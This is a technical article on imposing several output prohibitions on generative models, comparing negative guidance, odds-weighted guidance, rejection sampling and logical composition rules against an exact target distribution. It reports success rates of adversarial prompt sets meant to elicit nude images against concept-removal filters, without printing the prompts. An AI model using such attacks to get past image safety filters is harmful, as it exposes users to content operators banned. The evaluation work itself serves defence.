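# Combining many prohibitions in one generative model: does the result match the intended distribution?

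## What would it mean for many prohibitions to combine correctly?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. The people who run such models usually want to prohibit several kinds of output, such as violent pictures, a particular painter's style, copyrighted passages or a slur. Engineers can impose these prohibitions by steering an image model away from a concept during generation, blocking words, changing the model's internal weights, or writing the bans into the prompt (the text instruction that the model responds to).

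All of these methods can change outputs that nobody objected to, and several bans may interfere with one another. To judge whether a list of bans has worked, we therefore need to define what the model should produce with all the bans in force. Probability theory provides a definition that is simpler than most of the methods meant to achieve it.

### Generative models as probability distributions

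An image model given the same prompt a million times will produce some kinds of picture more often than others. The model defines a probability distribution, p(x), which is the chance of each possible output x. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) describes generative modelling as capturing the statistical structure of data in a form that lets one draw new samples, and distinguishes what a model has learned from how it draws samples. The base distribution is the one the unmodified model samples from.

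Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a neural network sees real images with random noise added at many strengths and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of tens or hundreds of steps. The predicted noise also provides an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log probability with respect to x, which points in the direction where a small change to the image would raise its probability fastest. The score is roughly minus the predicted noise, divided by the noise's standard deviation (Chen). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that scores lead samples towards likely regions without requiring the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At each step, though, the score belongs to the distribution of noisy images at that noise level, which is a blurred version of p(x).

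Guidance means adjusting the score during sampling to steer the result. By Bayes' rule, the score for images that show a concept c is the ordinary score plus the gradient of log p(c|x), where p(c|x), the concept posterior, is the probability that x shows c. For a half-finished, noisy x, *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that the finished image will show c. The most common version, classifier-free guidance, obtains the extra term as the difference between the network's scores with and without the concept. Negative guidance reverses the sign of that difference, so the sampler moves away from c. It is far from obvious that this subtraction is equivalent to conditioning on "not c".

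A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials turns them into probabilities. The sampler then draws one token, appends it and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. Setting a token's logit to minus infinity makes that token impossible at that step. A ban on a phrase or a topic is harder to express this way because it applies to the finished text, and the sampler has to choose the early tokens before the later ones have been generated.

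A third description, in terms of energy, covers both kinds of model. An energy is a function E(x) with p(x) proportional to exp(−E(x)), so low energy means high probability, and the score is minus the gradient of the energy. Adding two energies multiplies their unnormalised probabilities. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, use this to express logical combinations of requirements as arithmetic on energies. Each requirement has an energy of zero where x satisfies it and a large constant where x does not, so the sum is zero only where x satisfies every requirement. Adding that sum to the energy of the base distribution, and letting the constant grow without limit, gives the base distribution with all outputs that violate a requirement removed.

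### The target distribution

That last object is the exact target. For prohibitions c1 to cm it is

q(x) = p(x) / S if x breaks none of them, and q(x) = 0 otherwise,

where S is the surviving mass, the probability that an output of the base model breaks no prohibition. Dividing by S makes the remaining probabilities sum to one again. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call the same construction the gold model and give two reasons for preferring it to other distributions that obey the rules.

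One reason is that, among all distributions that never break the constraint, the gold model disturbs the base model least. Kim and colleagues measure disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new distribution. For the gold model, this divergence equals −log S. The other reason is that permitted outputs keep their relative odds. In the paper's example, a model gives "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence with "Africa". If a constraint permits both sentences, as a ban on swearing would, the ratio is still 100 afterwards.

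All this assumes that every output either breaks a prohibition or does not. That is reasonable for a banned word, but less so for a category such as "violent". *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that when 25 people rated an image generated from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory", 14 found it moderately harmful and 10 mostly harmful. If a ban on harmful images starts at "moderately", nearly all of the raters would apply it to this image; if it starts at "mostly", about 40% would. People's reactions do not always match the labels either. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators of generated images mentioned fear 233 times. Nearly half of those mentions concerned violent content, and the next largest group concerned images deemed not harmful.

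One can still impose a cut-off and use the exact target. Kim and colleagues did this for the sentiment of story endings, accepting a story only if a classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98. But a cut-off treats 0.97 and 0.99 as opposites. The alternative is a soft target, which makes outputs rarer in proportion to how clearly they show the concept. Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, define it for one undesired condition, and the natural extension to a list multiplies in one factor per prohibition:

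q(x) is proportional to p(x) × (1 − p(c1|x))^λ × … × (1 − p(cm|x))^λ.

When the strength λ is 0, the base distribution is unchanged. When λ is 1 and there is a single prohibition, the result is the base distribution conditioned on "not c". As λ grows without limit, probability concentrates on outputs that certainly do not show c. If every posterior is exactly 0 or 1, any positive λ gives the exact target.

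High strengths reduce the weight of images that most judges would allow. An image with a posterior of 0.1, which nine in ten judges would allow, keeps 90% of its weight at λ = 1 but only 66% at λ = 4. Whether this is caution or over-exclusion (the loss of outputs that no prohibition covers) depends on what the operator wanted, which is a good reason to state λ as part of the target.

To see how the targets differ, suppose a toy model draws only five pictures, and the operator bans violence and gambling. Everyone agrees on how to classify four of the pictures, but 40% of people would call the fifth, a boxing match, violent. The exact target below uses the majority verdict, and both soft targets use λ = 1.

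| Picture | Base | Exact target | Soft target | Soft target, violence listed twice | Always the meadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 40% | 50% | 55.6% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Harbour | 20% | 25% | 27.8% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Boxing match | 20% | 25% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Knife attack | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poker game | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### What to measure

The obvious measure is leakage, or how often forbidden content still appears. It should be compared with the unmodified model's rate, because rare content seldom appears even without a ban. When Alesiani and colleagues tested "not" queries on a set of handwritten digits, the unmodified model's outputs already satisfied them 90.0% of the time.

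A model can also get a perfect leakage score and still be useless. In the last column of the table, the model always returns the meadow. It never shows violence or gambling, but it also never shows the harbour, which should appear half as often as the meadow. Kim and colleagues' divergence detects this failure. Suppose an image model has a surviving mass of 0.9, and a particular harmless picture has a base probability of one in a million. The exact target lies 0.1 units from the base distribution, while a model that always returns that picture lies 13.8 units away.

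We therefore also need to measure whether permitted outputs keep their relative frequencies. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) treat this property as what separates proper conditioning from arbitrary constrained sampling. For a soft target, the frequency ratio of two permitted pictures should instead equal their old ratio multiplied by the ratio of their penalty factors. In both soft columns, the meadow and the harbour stay at two to one, while the boxing match correctly becomes less frequent relative to each of them.

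The two measurements can disagree sharply in practice. Takagi and Sugiyama built a test distribution from 12 clusters of points in three dimensions, declared three clusters forbidden, and compared samplers with the known target. Without guidance, the average posterior of the forbidden condition was 0.253, and the samples' Wasserstein distance from the target (a measure of how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other) was 3.6. Sign-flipped guidance at full strength cut the average posterior to 0.018. But it also raised the distance to 20.5, much worse than with no guidance, because the samples collapsed onto a few of the nine permitted clusters.

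Text models can fail in a similar way. Kim and colleagues required the word "amazing" in short texts, in one condition by asking for it in the prompt and then discarding any text that lacked it. All the remaining texts complied, but their average similarity to one another was 0.488, against 0.365 for the gold model, and the word appeared disproportionately often in the opening positions. The experiment required a word rather than banning one, so applying the result to prohibitions is an inference. The result still shows that texts can comply fully with a constraint and have a narrower distribution than it calls for.

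A method for combining bans should also be checked for how it handles order and repetition. The exact target depends only on which outputs remain permitted, so rearranging the list or writing "no violence" twice should not change it. The soft target doesn't depend on order either, because factors can be multiplied in any order, so a method whose result depends on the order of the bans is computing neither target. Repetition does change the soft target, because two identical factors act as one factor with twice the strength. This is why the boxing match drops from 16.7% to 10.7% when violence appears twice. Exact repeats are unlikely, but listing "violent", "gory" and "bloody" together would have much the same effect. One remedy is to treat the whole list as a single concept, "any of these", whose posterior does not change when an entry repeats. Takagi and Sugiyama did this when they banned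 planes, cars, ships and trucks together from a generator of small photographs.

### Rejection sampling

A simple procedure, rejection sampling, meets all of these criteria. It draws an output from the base model and returns it if it breaks no prohibition. Otherwise, it discards the output and draws again. This is exact because any one draw produces a given permitted output x with probability p(x), and some permitted output with probability S. Among the outputs that are returned, x therefore has a share of p(x)/S, which is its probability under the exact target by definition. The same procedure samples from the soft target if it instead keeps each output with a probability equal to the product of its penalty factors.

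The procedure takes extra computing time because it needs, on average, 1/S draws from the base model for each output it returns. In the toy example S is 0.8, so the average is 1.25 draws. For a model that breaks the rules once in a hundred outputs, it is 1.01. Lipkin and colleagues, who analyse the choice of a single token in this way, also express the expected number of draws in terms of the divergence. Since the divergence is −log S, the number of draws grows exponentially with the divergence of the constrained distribution from the base.

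When the surviving mass is small, rejection sampling needs many draws. The base model in Kim and colleagues' experiment wrote "amazing" in only 0.23% of its texts, so one acceptable text took about 435 draws on average, and roughly 37% of attempts would still have produced none after that many. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the accepted samples follow the right distribution but nothing guarantees how many rejections come first. Adding a prohibition can never raise the surviving mass, so it never reduces the average number of draws needed. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) write in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that rejection preserves the model's distribution but wastes computation, while greedy methods that enforce the rules during decoding distort that distribution.

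Rejection provides a reference for judging faster methods, even where it is too slow for everyday use. Takagi and Sugiyama used a version of it to test a ban on Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They generated 8,192 images without the ban, kept the 2,048 that a style detector rated least like Van Gogh, and treated these as an approximation of the target. A fresh batch filtered the same way still had an average detector score of 0.238. A method that scored zero would therefore be removing more than the filter did, which isn't necessarily a success when the concept is vague.

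### Three sources of error

A faster method can miss the target distribution because its formula is wrong, in which case it may be sampling accurately from some other distribution. Takagi and Sugiyama object that existing forms of negative guidance do not correspond to any explicit density. As a result, they argue, the strength setting has no clear meaning for the distribution of outputs, and more computation cannot systematically remove the bias.

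Even when the formula is right, the sampler can fail to produce the distribution it defines. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, investigated why combinations of diffusion models went wrong and concluded that the sampler was responsible, not the models. Adding the models' scores at each noise level does not give the score of the noised combination. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) makes the same distinction between the correctly composed score, which is hard to compute, and the simple weighted sum that many methods use instead. The two agree once no noise remains, but by then the sampler has followed the sum through the noisy steps. Du and colleagues demonstrated the failure on products and mixtures of wanted content. The cause they identify is that combining distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first. This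 should apply to subtraction as well, though this is an inference.

Finally, the concept estimates can be wrong. Alesiani and colleagues note that the posteriors their exact rules require are not directly available, so someone has to estimate them, for instance by training a classifier on noisy images. Rejection sampling has the same problem. If its filter fails to detect knives, it will remove the other forbidden outputs but keep the knives. Kim and colleagues list such filter errors as a limitation of their method. For contested concepts, it may not even be clear whose judgement the estimate should match, since a classifier that fits one group well will be wrong for another. The raters in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* scored an image made for the prompt "A person with schizophrenia". Some demographic groups gave it 1 (mostly not harmful) and others gave it 4 (completely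 harmful).

Different tests identify the three faults. If rejection sampling with the same filter leaks just as much, the error comes from the concept estimates. If the leak or the distortion shrinks as the sampler takes more steps or runs more samples in parallel, at least part of the error came from the sampler. If an error remains with correct posteriors and a sampler known to be accurate, it must come from the formula. Artificial distributions such as the 12 clusters are useful for this because the experimenter knows the true posterior at every point. Nobody knows the true posterior for photographs or essays, and a leak measured there usually combines errors of the method with errors of the detector used to measure it.

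## Does subtracting a concept's score mean "not that concept"?

Many image generators offer a negative prompt, a second text box where the user lists what the picture should not contain. The software usually applies it through negative guidance, which does not produce the intended distribution even with a single prohibition. Negative guidance pushes the image in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and this error favours some permitted images over others.

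### Dividing by the concept

The usual formula goes back to Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, who treated diffusion models as energy functions and defined AND and NOT for them. To require a concept c, they multiplied the base distribution by the concept posterior p(c|x). To forbid it, they divided:

q(x) is proportional to p(x) / p(c|x).

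By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), where p(x|c) is the distribution of images that show c. Dividing by the posterior is therefore the same as multiplying by p(x) and dividing by p(x|c). Write s(x) for the base score and s(x|c) for the score given c. Taking the gradient of the logarithm, with a strength w on the division, gives

s(x) − w [s(x|c) − s(x)].

The bracket points towards c, and w is the same for every image.

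Liu and colleagues warned that negation "can be ill-defined", since the opposite of "dark" could be "bright" or random noise, so they always paired a ban with a wanted concept. Desai and Vasconcelos (2024) left out the wanted concept in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*. They gave Stable Diffusion an empty prompt and a negative prompt describing a woman in a black dress on a red carpet, and it produced a white house with a garage and a lawn. Conditioning on "not c" would return pictures in roughly their usual proportions, because nearly all pictures lack that woman, including pictures of other women at other events. Subtracting the description's score instead favours whatever is least like the description. Desai and Vasconcelos wanted this effect because they used a caption of the house as a negative prompt to improve the picture of the woman.

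The divided density may not exist, because the ratio is infinite wherever p(x|c) is zero but p(x) is not. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ideal classifier would assign a posterior of zero to many images, and then no constant can make the probabilities sum to one.

The same can happen when the posterior never reaches zero. Suppose the base distribution is a bell curve with variance 1, and the images of c form a narrower bell curve with variance v. If v is small enough, dividing by the narrow curve raises the density far from the centre faster than the base distribution lowers it, and the total becomes infinite. At strength w, this happens when v is below w/(1 + w), which is 1/2 at w = 1. At w = 4, the formula fails for any concept with less than 80% of the base variance. A sampler will still return a picture, because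 it takes a finite number of steps, but there is no valid distribution for it to sample from.

### Conditioning on "not c"

The target for one prohibition at strength 1 is p(x) × (1 − p(c|x)), up to a constant. Its score is the base score plus the gradient of log(1 − p(c|x)). By the chain rule, that gradient is

−∇p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x)) = −[p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x))] × ∇log p(c|x).

The last factor is the familiar score difference, s(x|c) − s(x). The exact score is therefore

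s(x) − o(x) [s(x|c) − s(x)], where o(x) = p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x)).

This has the same form as the division rule, but with the odds weight o(x) instead of the constant w. The weight is about 0.01 when an image's posterior is 1%, 1 when it is 50%, and 99 when it is 99%.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Concept Removal Guidance* that this rule gives the correct score at every noise level, provided the posterior is computed for the noisy image. The rule works because the target is the base distribution minus the part of it that shows c. This subtracts probabilities rather than scores, and noising a difference of probabilities gives the difference of the noised parts. Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* that this does not work for products of distributions. It fails for quotients for the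 same reason. The guarantee also no longer holds if one multiplies the odds weight by a strength other than 1.

An example with four equally likely pictures shows how much the two rules differ. The table also includes the soft target at λ = 10 because it happens to have the same average posterior as division.

| Concept posterior | Base | Division | Exact "not c" (λ = 1) | Soft target, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
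| 0.9 | 25% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.8% | 20.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 8.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 88.4% | 39.8% | 72.1% |
| *Average posterior* | *37.8%* | *3.5%* | *17.7%* | *3.5%* |

The last two pictures are both fairly unlikely to contain the concept. Exact conditioning gives them similar probabilities, but division makes the last picture ten times as likely as the one before it. If the last picture's posterior were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, division would give it 99.9% of the probability, while its exact share would rise only from 39.8% to 40.0%.

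Division leaks less than exact conditioning, but an operator who wants an average posterior of 3.5% can get it by raising λ instead. That would keep three times as much of the third picture as division does, and almost eliminate the first. Division does worse on both pictures because it depends on ratios between small posteriors, which hardly matter for a ban, and is fairly insensitive to the difference between 0.5 and 0.9, which matters a lot. This probably also explains the collapse that Takagi and Sugiyama measured, in which sign-flipped guidance crowded its samples into a few permitted clusters.

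Koulischer and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same problem with a force field. In their example of three data points on a plane, one of them forbidden, the fixed-weight push is nearly zero next to the forbidden point, where the posterior is flat at 1, and strongest far away. They also tested both rules on a one-dimensional mixture of bell curves with known posteriors. The odds weight reproduced the permitted part of the mixture, while fixed subtraction at the same strength failed completely. They caution against drawing broad conclusions from this test because images have many more dimensions and negative prompts often work in practice.

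### Estimating the odds during sampling

The odds weight needs p(c|x) for a half-finished image, which a diffusion model does not report. Dynamic Negative Guidance, the method that Koulischer and colleagues propose, infers it from the path the sampler takes. The method starts from a guess at the prior, the share of all images that show c. At each step, the network predicts an average next position μ without any condition, and another, μ_c, on the assumption that the image will show c. Both predictions are bell curves with the same variance σ², so a step to x′ changes the log posterior by

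(‖x′ − μ‖² − ‖x′ − μ_c‖²) / 2σ².

A sample that lands nearer to μ_c therefore has a higher posterior, and the sampler uses this new value to weight its next push without needing a separate classifier.

The implementation departs from the theory. A network trained only on cats predicts trucks very badly, while the unconditional network handles both, so downward updates to the estimated posterior are much larger than upward ones. To compensate, Koulischer and colleagues multiply the updates by a "temperature" of about 0.2, add a small upward offset in some experiments and clamp the result. They also multiply the odds weight by about 5, against a typical weight of 0.5 for fixed guidance, so dynamic guidance is weaker than fixed guidance until the estimated posterior reaches about 9%. Their image experiments therefore test an approximation to a soft target rather than the exact rule.

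The approximation still did well. Koulischer and colleagues removed one class at a time from generators of handwritten digits and of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier counted the forbidden images and checked how evenly the rest covered the nine permitted classes. The team also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between 10,240 generated photographs and the permitted training photographs. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. When the removed class was aeroplanes, cars, birds or cats, and few forbidden images appeared, the dynamic method covered the permitted classes more evenly and had lower FID than fixed guidance. It also beat Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that adjusts the push by a hand-designed rule.

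Their test on Stable Diffusion was smaller but more relevant to over-exclusion. They tried a related ban and an unrelated one on each of five prompts. For "an English breakfast", they banned eggs and sausages, and then separately a view of a skyline. Hardly any breakfast includes a skyline, so the second ban should change almost nothing. Fixed guidance still altered the picture, including a teacup in the corner, while the dynamic weight fell to nearly zero and left the picture almost intact. The team did not use a detector to check that the eggs were gone, so the experiment provides evidence about collateral changes but not about leakage.

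The 2026 paper, by some of the same researchers, extends the rule to discrete diffusion, in which a model generates a sequence by repeatedly filling in or revising tokens. Its antibody experiment shows why one fixed strength cannot suit every ban. Koulischer and colleagues banned a common gene family and, separately, a rare one. A fixed strength tuned for the common family cut its leakage from 27.8% to 1.3%. The same strength was far too high for the rare family. It cut leakage from 3.2% to 0.2% but raised the distance from the permitted population from 0.007 to 0.326. A strength tuned for the rare family left leakage at 18.6% for the common one. With a single setting, the odds weight cut leakage to 1.0% for the common family, at a distance of 0.074, and to 1.6% for the rare one, at a distance of 0.010. It works for both because its initial strength depends on how common the family is, though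 it only halved the rare family's leakage.

### When the odds are unreliable

Choi and colleagues argue that the odds weight is fragile for open-ended concepts like "nudity", which is not a well-defined class the way a gene family is. One problem is that an error in the estimated posterior changes the weight most when the weight is already large. If the estimate is 0.51 instead of 0.50, the weight changes from 1 to 1.04, but if it is 0.99 instead of 0.98, the weight roughly doubles, from 49 to 99. Clamping limits this error, but then the clamp determines the weight.

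In their experiments, the estimate more often stayed too low. They say this is because the alternative, "everything except nudity", is too vague to be a coherent class, so the posterior rarely gets near 1 and the push stays close to zero. On P4D, a set of adversarial prompts for eliciting nude images, 51.7% of attacks succeeded against Dynamic Negative Guidance at a temperature of 0.5. Multiplying its strength by ten didn't help (64.2% succeeded). Raising the temperature to 2 cut the rate to 12.6% but made images from harmless prompts somewhat worse, and even a temperature of 1.5 blurred or oversaturated some of them.

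Concept Removal Guidance replaces the odds with a presence score, which measures how far the noise predicted for the user's prompt points towards the forbidden concept. The score sums this evidence over the steps so far and adds a forecast based on the network's current guess at the finished image. Below a chosen threshold, the sampler leaves the prediction unchanged. Above it, the sampler makes the smallest change that brings the score back to the threshold, so the push grows in proportion to the excess and does not explode as certainty approaches. Choi and colleagues then multiply this correction by a factor above 1, because that worked better.

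The table gives their results for nudity on an older and a newer version of Stable Diffusion. The attack columns show the share of adversarial prompts that produced an image the detector flagged. FID compares images from harmless prompts with the unmodified model's images, so it partly measures over-exclusion.

| Method | v1.4: P4D attacks | v1.4: MMA-Diff attacks | v1.4: FID | v3: P4D attacks | v3: MMA-Diff attacks | v3: FID |
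|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 85.4% | 94.9% | – | 67.5% | 48.6% | – |
| Fixed negative guidance | 33.8% | 45.3% | 51.7 | 13.9% | 9.0% | 35.8 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 13.9% | 56.0 | 13.2% | 2.4% | 34.1 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 16.4% | 36.1 | 6.0% | 2.4% | 35.5 |

Concept Removal Guidance stopped the most P4D attacks on both models, but its large advantage on harmless prompts appeared only on the older model. On version 1.4, Dynamic Negative Guidance disturbed harmless images more than fixed guidance did, whereas its inventors found the reverse. However, Choi and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 1.5 and used a different approximation to combine the ban with the user's prompt. In a separate test, 30 people tried to identify the painter imitated in each image when Van Gogh was banned. They recognised Van Gogh in 25.9% of the relevant images under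 Concept Removal Guidance, 30.4% under the dynamic method and 37.6% under fixed guidance. They identified the other painters correctly 82.0%, 72.4% and 81.6% of the time, respectively.

These are good results for a safety filter, but they don't show whether the method samples from the target distribution. The threshold rule limits the change at each step, but it isn't derived from a stated distribution of finished images. Permitted images could therefore look fine and still appear in the wrong proportions.

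Adaptive methods do not always block more prohibited content, either. In *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (2025), a vision-language model (one that reads both images and text) updates the negative prompt during generation based on the unfinished image. At one high guidance strength, 22.5% of P4D attacks succeeded against this method, compared with 5.3% against a fixed negative prompt. But the adaptive prompt reduced the match between images and their prompts by only 0.5%, compared with 5.4% for the fixed one.

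### Negative prompts that create the object

Subtracting a concept's score too strongly in the early steps can even make the concept appear. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024), Ban, Wang and colleagues applied the negative prompt "glasses" during only the first three of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 2. The finished portrait had glasses, although the one generated without a negative prompt had none.

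Their explanation is that the image has no face yet at this stage, only noise and a vague background. Subtracting a glasses-shaped pattern from an even background leaves a glasses-shaped pattern, and the network's next predictions strengthen it. Ban and colleagues call this the inducing effect and measured it on five pairs of prompts with ten random starts each. A negative prompt that stays on keeps cancelling the emerging object, but if it stops, the object survives because the predicted noise changes very little from one step to the next.

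The network also takes a while to locate what it should remove. In one example, the word "glasses" in an ordinary prompt matched the woman's face within four steps, but in a negative prompt it did so only at the eighth. Ban and colleagues therefore applied the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. A vision-language model judged the results closer to the original pictures than those with a full-length negative prompt in 83% of comparisons. However, the object disappeared less often, in 54% of cases against 63%. (The caption of their results table assigns these two figures the other way round, but the ratio they report between them fits only this reading.)

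Later researchers disagree about how widely the advice to start late applies. *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility* (2025) treats the negative prompt's delayed effect as a defect, because the layout of the scene is already set by then and the prompt can weaken unwanted content but not prevent it. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) applies the negative prompt inside the network's attention layers, which relate parts of the image to words, and finds that the prompt has most of its effect early. Using it for only the first quarter of the steps gave competitive results.

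Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team banned. "Close-up" describes the whole frame, which takes shape early, whereas glasses depend on a face forming first. The example schedules in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) cover both cases. One bans "extra people, cluttered" from the first step and switches to "blurry" at step 8, while another leaves the negative prompt empty until step 3.

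The odds weight suggests a more general answer than a fixed window of steps. In heavy noise the posterior is close to the prior, so the correct push away from a rare concept starts weak and grows only if the concept begins to appear. On Stable Diffusion, guidance peaked at different steps depending on both the prompt and the individual image. Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) offer indirect support in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*. To produce unfamiliar designs, their system adds each object it recognises in the unfinished picture to the negative prompt. When they instead used the complete list from the first step, with the same random start, a strange flowered bag became an ordinary plastic one.

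*VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) also varies the strength across the image, according to how strongly each region matches the forbidden words. It is used with models that finish in one to eight steps, which leaves little room for a late start. On 200 difficult requests, such as a bicycle without wheels, the method scored 0.420 for obeying the ban, or 0.545 at a stronger setting. Earlier methods for these models use a fixed strength and scored between 0.320 and 0.380.

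Another shortcoming is that the running estimate of the posterior rises only after the sample has moved towards the forbidden concept. This matters most in text models that fill in masked tokens and never revise them, because a single forbidden word may be in place before the estimate rises. Koulischer and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming in their 2026 paper and suggest using the posterior to change the token probabilities in advance, but leave that to future work.

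## When can the pushes away from several concepts simply be added?

With one prohibition, the odds weight gives the exact push away from the concept. With several, whether the sum of the separately computed pushes is correct depends on how the prohibitions overlap, and the separate posteriors do not contain that information.

### How overlap changes the push

Suppose a half-finished image has a 40% chance of becoming a violent picture and a 40% chance of becoming a picture of gambling. The chance that it breaks neither ban is

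1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + P(both),

where P(both) is the chance that the finished picture shows violence and gambling together. If the image could become a street fight or a poker game but never both, P(both) is 0 and the answer is 0.2. If the two are independent, P(both) is 0.16 and the answer is 0.36. If the second ban had only repeated the first in other words ("violent content", say), P(both) would be 0.4 and the answer 0.6.

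The exact push is the gradient of the logarithm of this chance. We write a and b for the two posteriors, and g_a and g_b for the score differences that point towards each concept.

| How the bans relate | Chance of breaking neither | Gradient of its logarithm | Weight of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 1 − a − b = 0.2 | −(a g_a + b g_b) / (1 − a − b) | 2 for each ban |
| Independent | (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.36 | −a g_a / (1 − a) − b g_b / (1 − b) | 0.667 for each ban |
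| Identical | 1 − a = 0.6 | −a g_a / (1 − a) | 0.667, once |

Adding the odds-weighted pushes is exact when the bans are independent. When the bans are mutually exclusive, the sum is a third as strong as it should be, so some forbidden content still appears. When a ban is repeated, the sum is twice as strong as it should be, which suppresses permitted images that resemble the concept.

Partial overlap between concepts is harder to handle because the gradient then includes a term for images that show both, and the sampler needs a score for that combination too. With m bans, there can be 2^m − 1 terms for single concepts and their combinations, or 1,023 for ten bans.

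If we don't know how the banned concepts overlap, we can only bound the chance that a sample breaks no ban. It is at least 1 minus the sum of the posteriors (or 0, if that is negative) and at most 1 minus the largest posterior. For ten bans with posteriors of 0.1 each, the chance can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and it is 0.349 if the bans are independent. Both extremes are realistic. The chance is 0 if all ten digits are banned and the sample is a blurry handwritten digit that could still become any of them, and it is 0.9 if the ten bans are synonyms for one rare concept.

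Whether two unlikely concepts are mutually exclusive or independent hardly matters. At a probability of 1% each, the correct weight is 0.0102 for exclusive concepts and 0.0101 for independent ones. The difference grows as more concepts are banned. Ten mutually exclusive concepts at 9% each need a weight of 0.9 each, about nine times what the independent formula gives.

The relevant overlap between concepts is their overlap given the current noisy image. If everyone agrees on what a finished image shows, each posterior is 0 or 1, and multiplying the separate probabilities gives the right answer however the concepts are related. At every earlier step, the image could still turn into several different things, so the same multiplication can be wrong.

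An operator can avoid the problem by estimating the posterior of "any of these" directly, as Takagi and Sugiyama did for their four kinds of vehicle. But someone then has to produce a new estimate whenever the list changes.

### Recursive rules for AND, OR and NOT

Alesiani and colleagues generalized this kind of calculation to any formula built from AND, OR and NOT, in a method called LoGDiff. At each denoising step, the method computes a probability and a push for every part of the formula, starting from single concepts. In the table, A and B are the probabilities of two parts, and g_A and g_B are their pushes.

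| Formula | Probability | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Single concept | Its posterior | Its score difference |
| NOT A | 1 − A | −[A / (1 − A)] g_A |
| A AND B, independent | AB | g_A + g_B |
| A OR B, independent | A + B − AB | [A(1 − B) g_A + B(1 − A) g_B] / (A + B − AB) |
| A OR B, exclusive | A + B | (A g_A + B g_B) / (A + B) |

To ban violence and gambling, one can write NOT (violence OR gambling). If the two are exclusive and each has a posterior of 0.4, the OR has a probability of 0.8 and pushes toward each concept with weight 0.5. The NOT reverses the direction and multiplies these weights by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives the weight of 2 found above. With the version of OR that assumes independence, the probability is 0.64 and the weights are 0.375, which the NOT reverses and raises to 0.667.

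The same list could be written as (NOT violence) AND (NOT gambling). This gives 0.667 each, which is wrong for exclusive concepts because a violent image never shows gambling, so the two halves of the AND are not independent. The user therefore has to choose the form that suits how much the concepts overlap, even though both forms mean the same thing.

Alesiani and colleagues prove that the rules are exact if every AND joins independent parts and every OR joins parts that are either independent or exclusive. This has to hold for every noisy image at every noise level, and the posteriors have to be correct. They also identify two situations in which someone can rewrite any formula to meet these conditions:

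- The concepts are values of several attributes, such as colour and digit. Every image has exactly one value of each attribute, and the attributes are independent given the noisy image.
- The concepts form a taxonomy, in which any two are either exclusive or nested. If this holds for finished images, it also holds at every noise level.

Ban lists are easy to handle in both cases. A ban on the digits 3 and 4 and the colours red and blue becomes NOT (3 OR 4) AND NOT (red OR blue), with exclusive ORs inside the brackets. In a taxonomy, a ban on animals makes a separate ban on dogs redundant. But violence and gambling fit neither case, because they can occur together, as in a casino brawl, neither includes the other, and they may not be independent.

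A trained network may model attributes as dependent even when they are independent in the world. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *COIND*, trained diffusion models on coloured digits and compared each network's joint posterior for colour and digit with the product of its two separate posteriors. These should have matched, but differed even when the training set contained every combination equally often. The mismatch was nearly twice as large when some combinations were rarer, and 17 times as large when some were missing.

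Exclusion also became less reliable when the training data was uneven or incomplete. With fixed-weight subtraction, the success rate for excluding a colour was 99.3% after balanced training, 81.6% after uneven training and 5.1% when combinations were missing. The formula pairs each ban with a wanted attribute, so some of the failures may be images that lacked that attribute. When Gaudi and colleagues added a training penalty for violating independence, the rate after uneven training rose to 92.4%. Real training sets are never balanced across every combination of concepts, so an operator who assumes independence is probably assuming a property the network hasn't learned.

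### What the LoGDiff tests measured

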